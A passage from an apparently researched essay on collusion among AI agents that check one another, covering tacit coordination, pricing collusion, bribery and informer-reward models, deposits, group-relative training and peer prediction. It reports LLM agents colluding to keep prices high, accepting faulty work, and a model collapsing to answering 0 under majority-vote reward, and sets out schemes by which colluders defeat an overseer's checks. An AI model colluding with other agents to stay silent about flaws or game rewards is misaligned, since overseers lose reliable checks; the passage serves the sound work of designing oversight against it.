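Using different models makes matching harder, but the models still find a common answer more often than people do. A panel member that notices a flaw has only two options, speaking up or keeping quiet, so agents that gain from all doing the same thing should find it easier to match than when naming a city. But naming the same city doesn't betray anybody, so the experiment shows only that such agents could coordinate on silence, not that they would.

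*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) also found that, without communicating, models often coordinate at least as well as people do, and that models from the same family do it best. The study varied the length of reasoning in two models, and longer reasoning didn't help either one. Blocking messages between agents therefore prevents explicit deals, but the agents still have a fair chance of making the same choice.

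Pricing experiments come closer to testing collusion itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices to maximise profit. Two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, so adding sellers eventually broke up the collusion, although the third made it worse. With two sellers, giving one less information about its rival's prices lowered the figure from 22% to 7%, and making one short-sighted lowered it to 10%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made little difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Differences in what agents know and how far ahead they plan may therefore be more useful to an overseer than differences in model size.

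Mixing models from different companies has a less consistent effect. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, filled four-seller markets with different combinations of models from four companies. Overall, mixed markets weren't significantly less collusive than markets with only one model. The market with one seller from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market, but mixed markets that included Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they contained. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers weren't always less prone to collude.

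An overseer could also keep changing the panel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests regularly adding new agents and shuffling existing ones between groups, so that outsiders that haven't learned a collusive strategy can disrupt it. But a newcomer that cares only about points will disrupt the strategy only when that earns it more than joining in.

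## Paying an agent to report its partner

The overseer sets the reward for exposing a flaw, but the guilty agent may offer its partner more to stay silent. Decades ago, economists studied how large the reward has to be when the checker is a factory inspector.

### What silence is worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a firm with an owner, an inspector and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner has to pay before learning which ones are good, so the inspector checks a sample and reports the number of faults found. In an AI system, the owner would be the overseer, and the inspector and worker would be two agents.

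If the owner can see every payment in the firm, a fixed salary is enough to keep the inspector honest, because the inspector gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the inspector's reports. But a fixed salary also gives the inspector nothing for reporting a fault, so if the worker can pay in secret, even a tiny bribe will buy silence. Economists call such a deal a side contract. Tirole expects most of these payments to be favours instead of money. He cites a sociologist's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and management found it hard to learn what was happening in the shops.

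The owner can prevent the deal by paying for reports. Suppose a reported fault takes *V* points from the worker, and a share *k* of every bribe reaches the inspector. The worker will pay at most *V*, so the inspector can't get more than *kV* for keeping quiet. A reward of *R* points for reporting therefore beats every possible bribe if

*R* ≥ *kV*.

If the partner's silence is worth 60 points to the worker and bribes lose no value in transfer, the reward for reporting has to be at least 60 points. If half of every bribe is lost, 30 is enough. Bribes lose value when the two agents have to hide them, or when they are favours that lose the worker more points than the partner gains.

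The owner could also reduce *V*. If a reported fault took only 40 points from the worker, a reward of 40 would be enough, but the worker would then have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole concludes that the possibility of such coalitions severely limits the incentives a firm can use, and that firms will tend to rely on impersonal rules rather than supervisors' judgment.

The condition covers bargains made after the inspector has found a fault. Bargains made before the work starts are harder to prevent. Suppose careful work takes the worker 10 points of effort, the inspector receives the full amount of any bribe, and a report takes 60 points from the worker and gives 60 to the inspector. If the worker is careless on purpose and the inspector reports it, as in a staged challenge, the penalty and reward cancel out, and the pair comes out ahead by the 10 points of effort the worker saved. The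 reward can't be more than 50 if it is to prevent this, but it has to be at least 60 to prevent ordinary bribes.

No reward meets both conditions, which fits Tirole's finding that secret payments can make the inspector useless however large the reward. But if half of every payment is lost, the inspector must give up 100 points to compensate the worker for the 50 it loses overall. Any reward from 30 to 100 then prevents both kinds of deal. An overseer may therefore achieve more by making it harder for agents to pay each other than by raising the reward.

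Tirole also warns against long relationships, because they give people more ways to return favours. He suggests this is one reason firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. The owner's task is easier if it can observe some result that depends on quality, because it can then tie the inspector's pay to that result. An overseer who can't judge the work even afterwards doesn't have this option.

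The worker may also bribe the inspector not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the owner can ignore this type of bribe if checking costs little and is likely to produce information. That makes sense, because an inspector that expects to find a fault worth 60 points gives up a lot by not looking. An AI checker that finds only one flaw in a thousand long proofs might accept a very small bribe.

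### Colluders that hide things from each other

So far, the worker and the inspector make a deal whenever it would benefit them both. Real bargainers often fail to, because each hides how much it would pay or accept. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies agents that can talk and make agreements but keep some information from each other, and works out which schemes withstand their collusion.

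In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), Laffont and Martimort consider a group deciding on a shared good, where each member's private information gives a clue to the others'. The planner can reach the ideal outcome if the members don't collude, but only a less efficient one if they might. The planner loses nothing by considering only schemes that are collusion-proof in the paper's weak sense, which leave the members no deal worth making with each other.

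An owner can also give one colluder information that the other lacks. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest choosing the inspector's reward at random and telling only the inspector. To see why this might help, suppose again that silence is worth 60 points to the worker and that no points are lost when a bribe changes hands. If the worker knows that a report earns the inspector 30 points, it offers 30 and keeps the other 30.

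Now suppose the owner picks a reward between 0 and 60, with every value equally likely. The average reward is still 30. The worker makes a single offer of *b* points, which the inspector accepts if its reward is smaller. The worker's expected gain is

(60 − *b*) × *b*/60.

The best offer is still 30, but it now succeeds only half the time, so the worker gains 15 points on average instead of 30. If honest work would net the worker 20 points, it cheats when it knows the reward is 30 and works honestly when the reward is secret.

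Keeping the inspector's reward secret makes no difference if the inspector makes the offer. It knows that the worker will pay up to 60, so it asks for 59 whether its own reward is 10 or 50. More generally, Ortner and Chassang find that random rewards are best only under some patterns of private information between the inspector and the worker, and the owner may not know which pattern applies. With AI agents, the overseer can easily give one of two identical copies a secret number. But the number doesn't stay secret if that copy can prove it to the other, for instance by showing it the original instructions.

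An inspector may also keep quiet out of fear. In a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the guilty party can credibly threaten to retaliate against anyone it suspects of informing. If the overseer acts only on reports, the guilty party can infer from any action that somebody informed. The overseer could make informers harder to identify by occasionally acting without a report, though this means investigating some agents for no reason.

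### One job, two servers

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, apply similar ideas to cloud computing. A client pays two cloud servers to do the same calculation, then compares their answers. It uses only two because paying for three would probably wipe out the saving from moving to the cloud, which Dong and colleagues estimate at 50% to 69% of a firm's computing costs. The danger is that both servers skip the calculation and send the same made-up answer.

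The solution uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out by fixed rules. Suppose each server earns 10 points for the job and spends 6 on the calculation. If the client suspects something, it can pay a trusted referee 25 points to redo the calculation. The referee has to charge more than the two servers combined, or the client would hire the referee instead. Each server also puts down a deposit of 40 points.

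Under the first contract, the Prisoner's contract, two matching answers earn both servers their pay and their deposits back. If the answers differ, the client calls the referee. A server with a wrong answer loses its deposit, which pays the referee, and the honest server gets what is left as a bonus. The honest server then ends up with 10 − 6 + 40 − 25 = 19 points. One server's results look like this:

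| | The other sends the correct answer | The other sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Send the correct answer** | 4 | 19 |
| **Send the agreed wrong answer** | −40 | 10 |

Honesty is better in both columns, although both servers would earn more by cheating together. In general, if *C* is the cost of the calculation, *F* the referee's fee and *D* the deposit, the contract works when

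*D* > *C* + *F*.

Here the deposit has to be more than 31. Anything smaller would make cheating together at least as profitable as betraying a cheating partner.

The servers can respond with their own secret contract, which Dong and colleagues call the Colluder's contract. One server, the leader, proposes a wrong answer and pays the other, the follower, a bribe of 3 points. The bribe must be less than the 6 points the leader saves by skipping the calculation. Each server also puts down a second deposit, which it loses to its partner if it alone doesn't give the agreed answer.

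If *P* is the pay for the job and *B* the bribe, this second deposit, *K*, has to satisfy

*K* > (*P* − *C* + *D* − *F*) + *D* − *B*.

With these numbers, *K* has to be more than 19 + 40 − 3 = 56, so suppose it is 60. The follower then does best to keep to the deal whatever the leader does. Even if the leader sends some other wrong answer, the follower earns 23 points, because it loses its first deposit of 40 but collects 60 from the leader and the bribe of 3. Sending the correct answer would have earned it 19. Both servers therefore send the agreed wrong answer. The leader gets 7 points and the follower 13, compared with 4 each for honest work.

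If the client offered a larger bonus for honesty, the servers could raise their secret deposits in response, and the two sides could keep raising the amounts indefinitely. The third contract, the Traitor's contract, avoids this escalation by letting a server inform on its partner while appearing to keep the deal. The follower waits until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid its deposit. It then reports the plan to the client, signs the Traitor's contract, and deposits 25 points to cover the referee's fee in case the report is false. It signs the Colluder's contract only after completing these steps.

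The follower sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract and the correct answer under the Traitor's contract. The client calls the referee, who finds that both servers cheated, and both lose their deposits of 40 points. The client then pays the follower 65 points, which covers its lost deposit, its pay and a bonus, and returns the follower's own 25. After spending 6 points on the calculation and collecting the bribe of 3, the follower has gained 22, compared with 13 if it had stayed loyal, and the leader has lost 43.

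The client also benefits. It collects 80 points in deposits and pays 65 to the informer and 25 to the referee, so it gets a correct answer for 10 points, half the usual price. A leader that foresees this never proposes the deal, so both servers do the calculation honestly and the client never needs the referee. When Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, each cost less than a dollar.

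This result requires an honest client, a referee who can redo the job, and a task with one correct answer that is hard to guess. The task can't be urgent, because blockchains may be slow. Each server must act only to maximize its own expected payoff, and money must move only among the parties.

The restriction on money seems to rule out an effective response by the servers, who could otherwise agree to destroy both secret deposits whenever the client calls the referee over matching answers. A server that informed would then finish with 22 − 60 = −38 points, so neither would inform. The client could make this pact costly for the servers by also calling the referee at random, but it would have to pay for those checks.

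Dong and colleagues leave repeated jobs for future work, and repetition weakens their result. Suppose the same follower can earn 13 points on every job by colluding, or 22 once by informing and then 4 on each later job for honest work. By the formula used for the cookie thieves, colluding is at least as good as informing if the discount factor is (22 − 13)/(22 − 4) = 0.5 or more. Servers that expect to share many jobs could therefore keep cheating even if the client offers the Traitor's contract. The client could respond by pairing each server with a new partner for each job.

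### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities already use a version of the Traitor's contract. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, so every member has a reason to confess before the others. American policy guarantees the first firm to confess freedom from criminal prosecution. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes the European truck cartel, whose members were fined a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

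It is hard to measure how many cartels leniency prevents, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. More confessions could mean that the policy works or that there are more cartels to confess to. Some regulators go further than forgiving informers and pay them. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms*, American experience in financial regulation and related areas suggests that giving informers a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips. But an increase in tips isn't a measure of how much wrongdoing the rewards deter.

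Leniency has also inspired a rule for pricing programs. The first program to leave a price cartel would get a guaranteed income if the others tried to punish it. In theory the regulator never has to pay, because the guarantee alone makes every program try to leave first. But *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that AI agents might exploit leniency by taking turns to collude and report.

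### Language models with something to lose

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits and informer rewards in *Breaking the Secret*, using simulated agents that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Ten agents picked jobs worth 100 points each from a shared pool. Two to five of them could collude, either by reserving jobs for each other or by physically blocking the other agents. Every agent put down a deposit at the start, and the first colluder to report its partners received their deposits.

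With no deposit, the agents always colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini stopped colluding completely at a deposit of 1,000 points, while DeepSeek needed 2,000. With moderate randomness, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at 2,500. The reward also mattered. At a deposit of 500, GPT colluded 53% of the time with the reward and 67% without it. Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. An agent that simply compared points would not become more willing to collude as the penalty increased.

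Liu and colleagues also report that the scheme restored the group's output. The group finished 62.3% of its jobs when two agents blocked the others, compared with 70.5% both when nobody colluded and when an informer reported the plan. But the informer was built into these runs, so they only show the effect of a report. The collusion rates are better evidence of whether a model would choose to make one.

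Colluders can answer this scheme with deposits of their own, as the two servers did. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the informer anonymous with a ring signature, which proves that a message came from someone in a group without revealing who. At a deposit of 1,000, removing this protection raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. Liu and colleagues calculate that colluders would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing the informer among ten agents. This seems too optimistic, since only the colluders are likely to know about the plot. Among three colluders, each loyal member has only two suspects, and in a pair it has one.

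False reports are another difficulty. An agent that makes one loses a deposit of *D* points if the overseer rejects it. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes lying unprofitable, but in their scheme a larger deposit also increases the reward. Suppose an agent claims to belong to a group of *n* colluders, and the overseer wrongly believes it with probability *p*. Its expected gain is

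*p*(*n* − 1)*D* − (1 − *p*)*D* = (*pn* − 1)*D*.

An agent therefore gains by lying whenever *p* is more than 1/*n*, whatever the size of the deposit. An agent that falsely accuses four others gains if the overseer believes more than one in five such lies. Setting the reward separately from the deposit would avoid this problem.

*Sticky Collusion* reports less encouraging results for fines. Its agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict on a partner's work, and the experimenters began deducting 10 whenever an agent accepted work without the complete log that the rules required. When they didn't explain the deduction, both agents still accepted such work in 66% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 98% with Gemini, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without a fine. None of these differences was statistically significant. A message naming the violation lowered the rate to 19%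 for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

The fine only cancelled what an agent earned for a correct acceptance, so a larger fine might have worked better. The agents had been colluding partly because the complete logs were too long to send. When the experimenters removed the length limit, the rule became possible to follow, and agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work.

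Deposits are easier to arrange in training than in a market. The overseer can give every agent the same starting balance without changing which actions score best, then deduct penalties from it. Training can then discourage the actions that lose points, whether or not the model cares about its balance. After training, a deposit may be just a number in the instructions. Even an agent that cares about the number can escape a penalty if someone resets the agent or restarts it under another name, so *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* stresses stable identities.

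### Judges and copies

The two-server scheme relies on a referee who can redo the job. An overseer who hires agents because nobody else can judge the work may have no such referee. Suppose the referee recognises the servers' shared wrong answer with probability *q* and otherwise approves it. An informer gains 22 points if the referee gets it right. If not, it receives its pay of 10 and the bribe of 3, but has spent 6 on the calculation and loses the 25 it put down, for a total of −18. Informing beats the 13 points for loyalty only if

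22*q* − 18(1 − *q*) > 13,

which requires *q* to be more than 77.5%. A larger deposit in the Prisoner's contract lowers this threshold by increasing the informer's bonus. At 100 points instead of 40, the referee has to be right only a little over 31% of the time. But a bigger bonus also makes it more tempting to mislead an unreliable referee.

Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rewarding only reports made before any damage occurs. The overseer then checks whether the accused agents do what the informer predicted. This works for robots that plan to block a corridor, because anyone can see them do it. It is much less useful when two agents plan to approve a subtly flawed proof, because the overseer would see them approve it whether or not they were colluding. Agents also can't report collusion that they don't recognise. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* points out that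 training might produce agents that collude without representing their behaviour as collusion.

The reward also works only if the servers care almost only about themselves. If the follower values each of the leader's points at *w* of its own, informing is worth 22 − 43*w* to it and loyalty is worth 13 + 7*w*, so it informs only if *w* is less than 0.18. An agent that cares even a fifth as much about its partner as about itself will stay loyal, and copies of the same model might care about each other much more than that. The overseer could raise the reward, but a follower that values the leader's points as much as its own would inform only if the bonus were large enough to cover both servers' losses.

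Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. The client would then reward two matching wrong answers, and neither copy would detect an error to report.

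## Scoring agents against one another

An overseer who has no referee can still compare the agents' work. One way is to rank it and give more points for better work, which sets the agents against each other. The overseer must then be able to tell which of two pieces is better. Another way is to give points for agreement, in the hope that agents working separately are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same mistake. This method only requires the overseer to know whether the answers match.

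### Dividing a fixed pot

Suppose four equally able agents share 40 points every round. The best work earns 20 points, the second best 12, the third 6 and the worst 2. Careful work takes 4 points of effort and always beats careless work, which takes none.

If all four work carefully, each earns 10 points on average and keeps 6 after subtracting 4 for effort. If all four are careless, each still earns 10 and keeps all 10. The overseer pays out 40 points either way, so a coalition of all four can save effort but can't raise its total. In Christiano's ten-agent market, by contrast, staying silent raised the group's total.

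Agents may still collude to save effort. An agent that works carefully while the others coast wins the top prize and keeps 16 points, but only until the others go back to working carefully. Coasting lasts if the discount factor is at least (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6, by the formula used for the cookie thieves. If careful work takes *c* points of effort instead of 4, the threshold is 1 − *c*/10, so the less effort careful work takes, the harder this collusion is to sustain.

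A coalition that excludes some agents has more to gain. Two of the four agents can normally expect 20 points between them. If they secure the top two places, they get 32 and the outsiders get 8. They might do this by sharing their findings, which could give the overseer better work and so wouldn't count as collusion. But they might also spoil the outsiders' work or, if the agents grade each other, mark the outsiders down. Christiano's suggestion of giving agents nearly opposed goals is safest with only two agents, because then there is no outsider to take points from.

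### Fruit pickers who held back

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studied a British fruit farm that used relative pay. At first, a picker's pay depended on how much they picked compared with that day's average for their field. A fast picker raised the average and so lowered everyone else's pay. As with a fixed pot, the pickers couldn't earn more as a group by all working faster. Partway through the season, the farm switched to piece rates, paying by the kilogram, and fast picking no longer reduced anyone else's pay.

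The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative pay. Pickers on relative pay had been holding back partly to avoid lowering each other's pay, especially when they worked alongside friends, but working with friends made no difference under piece rates.

The pickers might have held back out of kindness, or because they feared how the others would react if they didn't. One kind of fruit helps to separate these explanations, because it grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid the pickers from each other. When they picked this fruit, they were about as productive under relative pay as under piece rates, though kindness alone should still have slowed them down. This result also makes it less likely that the pickers just improved as the season went on, since practice should have helped with both kinds of fruit. It fits tacit collusion, which works only if members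 can notice when someone stops holding back.

Unlike fruit pickers, a language model doesn't get tired. If effort is no burden, the threshold in the four-agent example rises to 1, so no agent that discounts future points at all would join in the coasting. Concern for the other agents changes little. An agent that works carefully while the rest coast gains 10 points and takes 10 from the others, so it will work carefully unless it values their points as highly as its own. Copies that valued each other's points that highly would be indifferent between working and coasting.

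But AI agents can lose points by working harder. In Christiano's market, agents buy computing power with points, and elsewhere developers sometimes deduct points for long answers. Honest work can also mean giving up a shortcut that would score well. An overseer who uses rank pay can at least hide each agent's work from the others, as the tall shrubs hid the fruit pickers' work, until the scoring is over and preferably afterwards too.

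### Group-relative scores in training

A common method for training reasoning models looks a lot like rank pay. In group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model answers the same question several times. The training program scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, usually adjusted for how widely the rewards vary, so the group's scores always add up to zero. Without that adjustment, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get scores of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

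In the usual setup, subtracting the average reward from each instance's reward doesn't give the instances opposed interests. They all run on one model, and no instance keeps its score. Training uses the scores to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If the instances work separately, none can change another's reward, so the only way to beat the average is to earn a higher reward. The subtraction mostly makes training less noisy.

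The incentives change if the instances can affect each other. Suppose one of the two successful instances gives its answer to the two that were failing. All four now have a reward of 1 and a relative score of 0, so the helper's relative score has fallen by half a point. If it had ruined the other successful answer instead, its relative score would have risen to 0.75. Group-relative training would therefore tend to discourage help and encourage sabotage within a group. It is harder to predict whether the trained model would end up aiming to beat its copies or just to get a high reward.

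This method also can't detect a fault that every instance shares. If a coalition of *k* instances in a group of *n* earns one more point of reward, its total relative score rises by 1 − *k*/*n*, which is zero when the coalition includes everyone. Four instances that all keep quiet about a flaw get the same relative scores as four that all report it, so the scores give training no signal to change their behavior.

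Developers can also create a contest on purpose by giving copies of a model different roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes self-play in which a model both sets problems and solves them. As the setter, it earns reward for problems that are hard but solvable. A solver could help the setter by pretending to struggle with easy problems, but it would lose its own points unless the two roles shared a reward.

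### Points for agreeing

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for questions that nobody can settle. It scores each agent's report by how well it fits the other agents' reports. Suppose two reviewers read the same proof and each forms an opinion of it. The table shows how often each combination of opinions occurs, using numbers from an example by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*:

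| | Second reviewer thinks it sound | Second reviewer thinks it flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer thinks it sound** | 40% | 15% |
| **First reviewer thinks it flawed** | 15% | 30% |

The overseer gives both reviewers 1 point if their reports match. Suppose the second reviewer is honest. If the first thinks the proof is sound, the second agrees with probability 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. If the first thinks it is flawed, the second agrees with probability 0.30/0.45, or about 67%. In both cases the first reviewer does best by reporting honestly, so honesty is an equilibrium. Honest reporting earns each reviewer 0.7 points on average.

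The reviewers can also agree to call every proof sound. Their reports then always match, and each reviewer earns 1 point without reading anything. This is an equilibrium too, because a reviewer that changed its report alone would stop matching. Unlike a fixed pot, points for agreement let all the reviewers together increase their total, and the overseer learns nothing. Shnayder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with two agents, one task and two possible answers, any rule of this type that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that earns the agents more points.

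### Subtracting empty agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes this gain by using several tasks. Suppose the first reviewer reads proofs A and B, and the second reads B and C. The overseer gives each reviewer a point if their reports on B match, and takes a point away if the first reviewer's report on A matches the second's report on C. Since A and C are different proofs, a match between those two reports shows only how often the reviewers say "sound" in general.

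Honest reviewers match on the same proof 70% of the time. On different proofs they match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so honesty earns 0.195 points on average. The table compares this with some other strategies, assuming both reviewers follow the same one:

| Strategy | Matches on the same proof | Matches on different proofs | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report honestly** | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
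| **Always say "sound"** | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| **Toss separate coins** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Reverse every verdict** | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| **Say "sound" if the page count is even** | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

It is still an equilibrium for all the agents to call everything sound, but they no longer earn any points for it. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is also an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in their model gives the agents more points, even if they differ in ability. The overseer may have to scale up all the points to make them worth the effort of reading.

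A few trustworthy reviewers improve the result further. If there is any chance that each task has a trusted reviewer who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. When the other agents always say "sound", an agent earns nothing by joining them, but it earns a little on average by being honest, because its partner might be the trusted reviewer. The overseer doesn't need to know which reviewer that is. One helpful agent had a similar effect in Christiano's market.

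Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that agents don't know who else is rating their tasks. They say this rules out collusion between an agent and the one it is compared with. The agents also mustn't know which tasks overlap. If two reviewers know that B is the only proof they share, they can both call B sound, while one calls A sound and the other calls C flawed. Each then earns a full point.

### Strategies that survive

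If the agents all reverse every verdict, they earn exactly as many points as they would by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the agents would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it. An overseer could probably also detect the reversal by including a few proofs of known quality.

Reviewers have a stronger incentive to merge grades. Suppose they mark essays from 1 to 5. When one reviewer thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other is more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Both can then score higher by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on 17 online courses. The condition that prevents reviewers from gaining by merging grades held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more.

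Their solution, the Correlated Agreement rule, counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Reviewers then gain nothing by merging grades, but they may not lose anything either. If one reviewer often sees an ape in a photo where their partner sees a monkey, the rule may treat the two labels as interchangeable, and then it can't reward a reviewer for telling them apart. The rule could distinguish every grade in only about half of the 104 questions in the data. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, for some patterns of opinion, no rule of this general type makes honesty strictly better than every other strategy apart from relabelling.

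The strategy in the last row of the table is a bigger problem. Reviewers that judge a proof by its page count always match on the same proof but match only half the time on different ones, so they earn more than two and a half times as much as honest reviewers. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that peer prediction generally ignores such possibilities, and give the example of students who might grade an essay by its length. Copies of one model, which already match unusually often when asked to name any city, may settle on the same feature more easily than students would.

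A small chance of meeting a trusted reviewer isn't enough to make honesty the better strategy. If a share *t* of reviewers are trusted and the rest use the page count, an honest agent earns 0.195*t* on average, and one that uses the page count earns 0.5(1 − *t*). The honest agent earns more only if more than about 72% of the reviewers are trusted.

The overseer can avoid all of these strategies by not awarding points for agreement between agents. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider an overseer with a trusted evaluator who can check a limited number of reports. An agent earns points for matching the evaluator if its report is checked, and a flat amount otherwise. Its points don't depend on what the other agents report, so the agents gain nothing by coordinating their reports. They find that this scheme gives stronger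 guarantees, with fewer checks, than a large set of peer-prediction rules.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. How many checks an overseer needs depends mostly on how heavily reviewers weigh effort against points. Suppose a reviewer earns 10 points for matching the evaluator, which agrees with an honest reviewer 70% of the time and with one that always says "sound" 55% of the time. The honest reviewer then earns an average of 1.5 points more per checked report. If reading a proof is as bad for the reviewer as losing 0.5 points, the overseer has to check at least a third of the reports. If it is only as bad as losing 0.01 points, checking fewer than one in a hundred is enough. Random checks therefore look much more promising for AI agents than for paid crowds, as long as the overseer can judge some of the work and the agents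 can't tell which.

### Whether people find the empty answer

An equilibrium that pays well in theory matters less if players don't find it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they do, using an online game about Halloween. A small group of players visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears. The house was equally likely to be one where 20% of the sweets were M&M's or one where 70% were. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players according to how their claims compared. They couldn't talk to each other, but they played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group and could see a summary of past claims.

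In the first version, groups of three earned the most, $1.50 each, if everyone claimed M&M's, while honest play earned $0.91 on average. By the end, about 46% of the groups had settled on always claiming M&M's and only 5% on honesty. In the second version, claiming M&M's and claiming gummy bears paid equally well, which should have made it harder to agree on one of them. Even so, 36% of the groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and fewer than 4% on honesty.

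Gao, Mao and colleagues then tried payment rules for groups of four that made unanimous claims unprofitable. Fewer than 5% of these groups found any of the remaining uninformative patterns in which each player sticks to one claim. But no group settled on honesty, and many players seemed to choose their claims roughly at random. When other players received $0.90 a round whatever they said, two thirds told the truth throughout.

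Honesty required no effort in this game, so a flat payment could elicit it more easily than in a real review. The rules also scored one task at a time, without Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because players had many possible answers and found it harder to settle on one. The flat-pay result probably applies least to point-maximising agents, which would have no reason to prefer the truth.

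### Majority votes as a reward

Researchers now use agreement to train language models on questions without answer keys. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns reward. Researchers hope that the majority is usually right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard argument that if each answer is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows. On a yes-or-no question, if three votes are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

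Hard questions are often of the second kind, and copies of a model don't make independent mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 difficult science questions. Majority voting gave worse results on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other, and the level of agreement did not predict whether the answer was correct.

Training on such votes strengthens whichever answer is ahead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. *SIMIT* (2026) shows how unlikely a correct minority is to recover. If there are *K* possible answers, the leading one is ahead by a margin of *δ*, and the model samples *N* answers in each of *T* rounds, the chance that another answer ever takes the lead is at most

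*T*(*K* − 1)e^(−*Nδ*²/2).

With four possible answers, 64 samples a round, a lead of 50 percentage points and 20 rounds, this is about 2%.

That calculation treats each question alone, but a model can also learn from other questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard maths problems. After 20 training steps on a nearly separate set of problems, the majority was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as sampling noise would produce. The vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of responses. But the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while the same gap hardly changed in a model trained with the correct answers.

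Much longer training can end in the empty equilibrium. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its sampled answers were 0, so each matched the majority and earned full reward.

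People trying to reach this equilibrium must risk some mismatches while they learn what the others will say. When the voters are copies of one model, an update that makes "0" more likely changes all of them at once, even if they never bargain and don't want points.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction would give this model no points, because its answers also match on different questions. The subtraction would take few points from a model that always answered with the first number in the question, because its answers would match on the same question but usually differ between questions, as verdicts based on page counts do.

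### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate model, the expert, first estimates how likely one agent's answer is. It then reads a second agent's answer to the same question and estimates again. The second agent's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

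If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4%, its author scores log 4, or about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how the agents' answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. When those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of agents and experts are large enough.

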